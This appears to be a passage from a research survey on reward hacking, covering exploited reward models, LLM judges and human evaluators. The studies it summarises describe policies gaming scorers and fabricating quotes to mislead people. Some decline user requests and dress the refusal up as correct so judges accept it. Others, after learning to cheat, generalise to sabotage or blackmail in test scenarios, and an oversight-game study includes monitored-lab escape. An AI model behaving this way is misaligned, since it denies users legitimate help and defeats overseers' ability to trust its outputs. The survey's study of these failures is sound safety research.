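In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the original policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no clear further gain. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains an auditor to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. It reduces the policy's reward whenever the auditor flags an answer. This removes the benefit of known exploits, but the auditor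 is also a learned model that the policy can try to fool.

### Reward models that score each step

Most reward models give one score to a whole answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so that training can reward sound reasoning and not just a correct answer reached by luck. Developers use these models mainly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer against the correct one.

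In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step, so it had no error to find in a solution that contained no mathematics.

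The Skywork policy did write out solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested what it was earning reward for by rewording them without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, but the reworded solutions scored only 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it cannot have come from solving the problems, because accuracy was so low.

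A fixed test would have missed this, and a direct attack would have been misleading. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from both families' 7-billion-parameter models usually changed by less than 0.1. An optimised string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork model's score on flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 but did not raise the Qwen model's score at all, even though the Qwen model was the one that failed completely in training. Because the attack added text to flawed solutions, it could not reveal that the Qwen model gives full marks to a solution with no content.

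The setting was close to the worst case because the policy could initially solve almost none of these problems, which left training with few correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process rewards with a check of the final answer. This would have stopped both failures, but it works only for tasks where the final answer can be checked.

### Whether fresh labels can keep up

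All these policies trained against a frozen reward model, which fresh human labels could have corrected during training. In the discussion under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the essay's doubt that labelling could keep pace. Greenblatt argued that a reward model need not be right about every answer, only about those the current policy is likely to give. If the policy starts to exploit an error, people label some of the resulting bad answers, and the next reward model is trained to correct the error. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in the meantime. On this view, weak robustness increases the number of labels RLHF needs but does not make it fail, and that number should fall as models improve. People must still be able to recognise a bad answer, but Greenblatt considers that a separate problem.

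Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR AI, who co-wrote the essay, accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. Gleave thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. The disagreement is partly about how many corrections the reward model would need. A modest number would be enough if each one taught it to reject a whole family of bad answers, but if nearly every exploit needed its own correction, the number could grow exponentially, and people might as well score the policy's answers directly. Gleave also expects the need for labels to rise. RLHF has mostly brought out abilities that a model already had, whereas training a model to outperform people would take many more steps, and the policy could then find exploits faster than people could label them.

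Greenblatt's premise about the current policy has some support. In the tests by Bukharin and colleagues, ordinary training exposed far fewer errors than a dedicated adversary did, so a reward model can be badly exploitable and still be usable for a while. Some exploits are also very easy to catch. Anyone who read a few of the answers that the Qwen model scored highly would have seen the problem at once. But the policy trained against that model reached a perfect score in fewer than 100 steps, so the labels would have had to arrive quickly.

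Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of fresh labels, again using a gold model instead of people to provide them. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest. But improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

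Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this sort. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra true reward of

βd log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Together with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured, this pattern suggests that data can compensate for weak robustness, as Greenblatt claims, but that the amount needed rises quickly. Neither calculation shows how quickly it rises for today's models. Aouad and colleagues studied a fixed set of comparisons, whereas fresh labels go to the answers where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The policies and reward models in the experiment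 by Wolf and colleagues had fewer than half a billion parameters.

Resetting the policy between rounds made a large difference. When Wolf and colleagues returned it to its original state before each round, performance was reliable. When they continued from the latest version, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model was improving. They attributed this mainly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which left little for further training to work with. Gleave had suggested a similar remedy in the discussion, which was to roll the policy back to the last checkpoint after each batch of labels and retrain it with the corrected reward model, so that it would keep no effects of being rewarded for bad behaviour. Every reset discards progress, though, which would matter most in the long training runs Gleave has in mind.

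The KL penalty did less than Greenblatt's argument requires. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. It prevented the fall in true reward, but at any given KL divergence the policy's true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Greenblatt also mentioned *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would persist in a hidden form, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed this. It found that policies trained with DPO and related methods also get better and then worse as they move away from the original policy. When quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, the curve has the same form, d(α − β log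 d), that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. The errors evidently come from the limited comparisons, whether or not there is a separate reward model.

### Whether reward hacking spreads

Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about what would happen if hacking occurred. Greenblatt expected harmless failures, such as somewhat worse answers, which companies would have commercial reasons to fix. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could train part of the policy to work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only make it better at fooling the training process.

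In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, told it about ways to pass without solving the problem, and rewarded it for passing. They then put it in unrelated situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misaligned behaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

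Whether learning to hack leads to broader misalignment seems to depend on how the training presents the hacking. Jose and Stastny used *inoculation prompting*, adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to hack, but scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that never had. The method is easy to apply but not dependable. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested in a replication, and Anthropic reports that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

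Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but the documents increased its misalignment after it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

Prior training in good behaviour may give a model only temporary protection against rewards for bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade helping with harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. One reward favoured answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the constitution-trained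 models to 60%, but by step 120 the difference had almost disappeared. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

The other reward came from coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. On one test, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to hack, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's. The earlier training still had some effect. The constitution-trained models hacked less on written tasks that did not resemble the coding tasks, and after training to answer harmful requests, they lied little more than before.

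These findings count against Greenblatt's expectation that hacking is harmless, but most of them come from rewards that plainly conflict with what the model has learned is right. When a model exploits a reward model's preference for long answers, there may be nothing to mark this as cheating. If inoculation prompts work by stopping the model from seeing an exploit as cheating, then such exploits may be less likely to lead to other bad behaviour. There is some evidence that they still can. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* reports that a policy trained only to game coding tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). On whether bad behaviour is hard to remove, the failed reminders show that it persists after a change of prompt, which is a much weaker remedy than retraining with corrected rewards.

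## Language models as judges

When no program can check an answer, training still depends on a reward model or a language model acting as judge, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

A developer can use a prompted language model as a judge without collecting human comparisons. The developer gives the model the request, the answer and grading instructions, and turns its reply into a reward. Editing the instructions changes what the judge rewards. If they ask whether the answer is correct, the reward can depend on how much more likely the model is to reply "Yes" than "No". If they ask for a score from 0 to 9, the reward can be the average Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to score x.

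### Rewarding what looks correct

A judge that has no correct answer to compare with can only go by the answer in front of it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores how plausible an answer looks, which usually goes along with being correct but can come apart from it under training. Suppose a share *a* of the policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share *t* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

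(1 − a)f − a(1 − t),

which can never be more than 1 − a. A policy that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points of undeserved approval. One that is right 20% of the time can gain 80.

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was that low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the models could reason, they got 76% to 88% of the answers right, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The large gap therefore comes from handicapping the model, but a model working near the limit of its ability would also make many mistakes.

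Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, and to reject when unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it was able to check them but mostly did not when it had an answer to approve.

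Suppose a judge answers the question first, independently of the policy, and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. This guarantee is useful for school mathematics but weak for tasks the judge cannot do. On programming problems with best-of-16 selection, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's undeserved approval from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, undeserved approval rose from 59 to 64. Scalable oversight needs judges for work they could not do themselves, and this remedy is weakest there.

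### Small policies against frozen judges

Zhou's policy mostly judged itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) paired separate policies and judges, so that one could change while the other stayed the same. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to school math problems. The judges were eight off-the-shelf models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which stayed fixed during training. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps of 64 solutions, without a KL penalty, and Wang regularly tested the policy on 200 held-out problems.

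Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings, which is about as much as chance would produce, and in most pairings it fell. The judge's acceptance of those same answers rose in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded it, eight of which are shown in the table.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Held-out accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Fooled share |
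|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 67% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 97% |
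| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 41% |

The *AUC* is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The *fooled share* measures how far training pushed the judge's false positive rate from its starting value towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150.

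The strongest judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but gave the total as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41.

That solution contains no tricks. Wang examined 220 accepted answers, in which the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were generally no longer than the ones it rejected, so the policies were not exploiting a bias toward longer answers.

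Accuracy on the training problems rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, in one case from 51% to 74%, so most of these runs would have seemed to be going well to anyone who checked only those problems. When Wang examined that pairing after 50 steps, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points, but when the policy always chose its most likely next token, accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The policy was giving its usual answers more consistently but showed little sign of being able to solve more problems. Training on true rewards had the same early effect, so this pattern is not itself a sign of hacking.

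In that control, Wang repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it might not have improved in so short a run under any reward. The short run does not explain the smaller policy's losses, however, because that policy ended at 9% under the weakest Qwen judge and at 32% under true rewards.

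### The judge's quality or the gap

One view is that the difference in ability between policy and judge determines how badly such training goes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the kind that ranks chess players, and the overseer wins with probability

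1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H its opponent's. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. These ratings measure skill at one particular game. In the model, skill stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once a player has mastered the game.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, hiding and finding a backdoor in code, and a simulated escape from a monitored laboratory. They estimated the chance that a chain of overseers, each helping to check the next, would successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimate was 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for backdoors and 9% for the escape.

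Even these results depend on more than the gap in ability. In the debate and escape games, the overseer's rating rose with its general ability, while the opponent's rating hardly changed with its own, so the results depended mostly on the overseer. The models also played from prompts, without training against the overseer, so the estimates leave out the effect of optimisation pressure.

Wang tested the gap view under training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy, in both size and skill at the task, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the gap determined how long a judge resists being fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its fooled share reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. A second comparison of this kind had the same outcome. Across all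 twelve pairings, the fooled share was lower where the judge's AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled share's correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

This favours the judge's own quality, but twelve small pairings are not enough to settle the question. Wang computed the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy. Because there were only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, which makes the gap and the AUC hard to tell apart. The interval for the difference between their correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and even that is too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies and so are not independent. Each pairing also rests on only two to four runs.

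The design also doesn't test a judge much weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family and solved about as many of the problems (58.5% against the policy's 61%). Wang cites a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening a frozen judge sped up the hacking. But weakening a judge both lowers its own ability and widens the gap between it and the policy, so that result fits both views.

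Model size does not reliably predict a judge's quality either. The same small policy fooled judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families 37%, 67% and 85% of the time.

Nor is average accuracy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that do have the correct answer to compare with. Some of these still accept certain answers with no mathematical content. For each of 14 known patterns of this kind, Lyu and colleagues measured the share p of the policy's answers that followed it before training, and the judge's false positive rate on it. With N answers per training step, the pattern at first earns about

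N × p × (false positive rate)

undeserved rewards per step. A policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern for which this product was highest. The false positive rate alone picked the right pattern in only six. The study also included the fine-tuned checker that had failed in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. It was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in three runs out of three on hard problems, and the original model in one out of three.

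This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the harm depends on whether the policy can find the judge's errors. That depends on both models, though not simply on which is more capable. Problem difficulty also matters, since exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training compared each answer with seven others to the same problem, and when most of those failed, a trick the judge accepted gained about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Their method predicts which known error a policy will exploit first, but is less informative about how often policies discover errors on their own.

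### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave their verdicts immediately. A judge that first writes out its reasoning might be harder to fool, and Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, and trained some of them to reproduce its written reasoning as well. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges on general requests, for up to 1,200 steps.

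Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking, with near-perfect scores from its own judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and neither a KL penalty nor a detailed list of grading criteria for each request prevented it either. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving on gpt-oss-120b's scores too. Measuring the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test would not have predicted this difference, because a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

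Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently declined the user's request and added text that made declining look like the right response. During training, its scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, presumably when it found this strategy. The reasoning judges had produced better policies only according to a judge that the policies could also fool.

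The small Llama policy's strategy also deceived much stronger judges that it had never trained against. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the comparisons in creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5 (85%) and nearly as many as o3 (92%), but only 39% on harder, more technical prompts. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar strategy and won 91% in creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. Policies that started from the two other base models did not do as well on the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 is an old judge, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

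Some reasoning judges did not see gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and learned from rewards for matching its scores. Policies trained against these judges hacked them in the ordinary way but did not fool gpt-oss-120b, even though the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with it almost as well (0.85). Perhaps a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so outputs that fool the judge also fool that model. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and it would not explain the GPT-4.1 result. If they had looked only at the scores, they would have reported a success. Other studies that use a large model as the standard of truth run the same risk.

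### Errors that judges share

As Gupta and Joshi reported, judges tend to err together, which limits what a second judge can catch. Zhou gave the self-judging policy's wrong answers to other judges. A Llama model accepted 48% of them before the training and 57% afterwards. The acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model more than three times the policy's size. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55%.

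When that panel served as the reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% before training to 73% after. The share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Any rule for combining their votes in which an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer's chances will then also favour more plausible answers. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all the judges, and no such rule can keep out the most plausible ones.

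Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge almost never fooled a Llama model, but some of those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges did. An answer that gets past a better judge may be more convincing in general. If so, improving the judge makes hacking rarer but leaves errors that a second model is less likely to catch.

### Too many checks in one call

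Developers often give a judge a long list of requirements and ask for all the verdicts at once. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether an attacker can exploit this without improving the work. The test used attempts to replicate research papers, and experts had graded each attempt against a hundred or more criteria. The attacker changed only an accompanying report, which argued that the attempt had succeeded. It wrote eight versions of the report and submitted the one that the judge scored highest.

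Claude Opus 4.8 was both the attacker and the judge. On one submission, choosing the best of eight reports instead of using a single one raised the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepted from 0.152 to 0.408. On another, the share rose from 0.080 to 0.303. When Akinwande and colleagues split the second submission's criteria into small groups and gave each group to a separate call, the share under attack fell to 0.042.

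Splitting also made the judge more accurate when nobody was attacking it, and a larger budget for a single call did not. With 116 criteria, agreement with the experts was 0.60 for a single call, whether or not it had the full budget of the split version, and 0.79 after splitting (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Akinwande and colleagues describe the chance that a call catches an unmet criterion as

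ρ · g(b/n) · h(n),

where n is the number of criteria in the call and b its budget. The factor ρ is the chance that the available evidence can expose the failure at all. The factor g rises with the budget per criterion, and h falls once n exceeds what the judge can keep track of. A bigger budget raises g but leaves h where it was. The judge then settles some criteria without really checking them, and a favourable report can tip those verdicts.

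The fall from 0.303 to 0.042 was the largest among the four submissions. The average reduction was 0.090, so the other three fell by only about 0.03 on average. Splitting also did little for code review, even though choosing the best of eight descriptions had raised the share of defective code changes approved by the judge from 12% to 44%. The judge can usually check each code change by itself, so overload was not the main problem there.

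Splitting also does not stop an attacker who has a persuasive argument for each point. On legal documents, one-sided memos raised the rate of wrongful acceptance from 0.33 to 0.51, and splitting lowered it only to 0.40. Adding a critic to argue the opposite case reduced it to 0.16. An attacker that could see which criteria the judge still rejected and rewrite the memo over five rounds got 55% of the unmet criteria accepted at least once by the split judge, and 52% by the single call. A policy in training resembles this adaptive attacker more than the one that picks from eight drafts, because it also adjusts to each round of verdicts.

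Overload can arise in ordinary training too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code until the language-model judge wrongly accepted them. A separate check on answer style stopped this in later runs.

### Training the judge against attackers

Rewriting the judge's instructions has a poor record as a defence. Liu and colleagues rewrote theirs several times to target the deceptive answers, and gpt-oss-120b still accepted those answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's account of systems that automatically improve their own prompts, describes a worse case, in which an optimiser replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder. The optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to human ones. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, even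 though the judge's replies had become unreadable and the software was recording a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Wahi now treats the judge as an adviser whose approval can never override a failed mechanical check. The evidence comes from one developer's test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and mechanical checks cannot assess the qualities that developers needed a language model to judge.

The alternative is to train the judge adversarially. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call the judge the *verifier* and the policy the *prover*. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles. When told to be helpful, it was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and when told to be sneaky, it was rewarded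 for wrong but convincing ones. The next round's verifier trained on these solutions as well. Ideally, the game ends with a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Over five rounds, new sneaky provers, including some trained with rewards that the game had not used, needed more and more training to fool the verifier. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training computation, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. At a thousandth of the size, some attacks kept succeeding until the last round. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable.

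These results fit the idea that better judges are harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to the verifier can easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, a smaller gap between judge and policy is not always safer, and a model may be a poor judge of its own copies.

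The game also made the policy less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions, without changing the answers, so that a verifier can check them. Accuracy on their test problems was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their own version of the original game. They ran only a few rounds with small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

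Hardening works well against crude tricks. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that with a hardened 30-billion-parameter judge, none of ten training runs collapsed on either of two mathematics benchmarks. Without hardening, five of ten collapsed on one benchmark and three of ten on the other. Newer models may also resist such tricks better from the start, though unevenly. Lyu and colleagues examined two Qwen models from 2026. One accepted a particular answer with no content on 85% of problems, while the other accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 1.5%.

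The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiments are harder to train against, because they differ from correct ones only in the mistake. To learn to reject them, a judge needs many examples that have been correctly labelled as wrong. Kirchner and colleagues could label solutions reliably because they had the right answer to every problem. Developers mostly use language-model judges for work that has no answer key, and experiments on school mathematics do not show whether a verifier made more robust there would also be harder to fool about an essay or a research plan.

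## Human judges

Most alignment schemes depend on human judgment at some point. Reward models learn from people's choices, and researchers who suspect a machine judge has gone wrong usually ask people or read the answers themselves.

In 2018 the AI safety writer Wei Dai argued that people probably have adversarial examples too. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human judgment and values to differ. An AI that sincerely tried to help could trigger such failures. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or invent pleasures that part of their motivation could not resist. If they asked it for advice, it might produce a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that looks for whatever people like best is in effect searching for inputs on which their values fail, even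 if it isn't trying to harm them.

Dai also thought that AIs that manipulate people on purpose would have an advantage over AIs that protect people. Manipulation is easy to learn because the AI can check whether its target has accepted the intended view. Defense is harder because the AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference.

Researchers disagree about how closely people resemble classifiers. The parallel with machine learning led Dai to think that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and often badly outside it, a gloomier view than treating human failures as rare bugs in a system that mostly works. Others replied that explicit reasoning has worked far from the environment where humans evolved, whereas a classifier can fail on a picture barely different from its training data. People can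 also check a quick intuition against slower reasoning, and they feel confused when the two conflict. Dai agreed that this stops many manipulation attempts by other people, but doubted it would work against stronger optimisation. Intuition and reasoning can err together, as when people argue themselves into what they want to believe. Dai suggested that cults and conspiracy theories already exploit this.

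Another objection is that researchers have no correct answers to check values against. A picture of a dog has a correct label, but when an argument changes what someone values, it is unclear what would make the new value wrong. One possible standard is what the person would endorse after careful reflection in safe conditions, but nobody can measure that. The experiments therefore test judgments of fact, where researchers can tell when a person is mistaken.

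### Answers that training made more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether ordinary training teaches a model to fool people. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. An average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the programs were correct.

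Wen and colleagues hired evaluators with relevant experience. The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programming evaluators were computer science and electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict on a reading question, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program.

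No evaluator took part in the training itself. The reading policy trained against either a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, or a general one, which had learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chat models. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. This reward's correlation with a person's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

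Training hardly improved the policies' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before to after | False positive rate, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
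| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. But the readers had done only slightly better than chance before the policy was trained, so three minutes was too short for many of these questions from the start. The programming evaluators began with a lower error rate, and they made more mistakes on the trained policy's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the results.

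The trained reading policy invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found believable, and it defended one answer consistently. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming policy wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

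Wen and colleagues also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less, so the flawed rewards caused most of the effect. The policies trained on those rewards had learned to exploit weaknesses in a stand-in for human judgment, and people they had never encountered had the same weaknesses.

### How ordinary the training was

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reading policy saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the right answer. The reward models never saw the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.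 When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model by switching to a newer Llama model, having it reason before answering, and showing the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

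In an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut off long inputs to save computation, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

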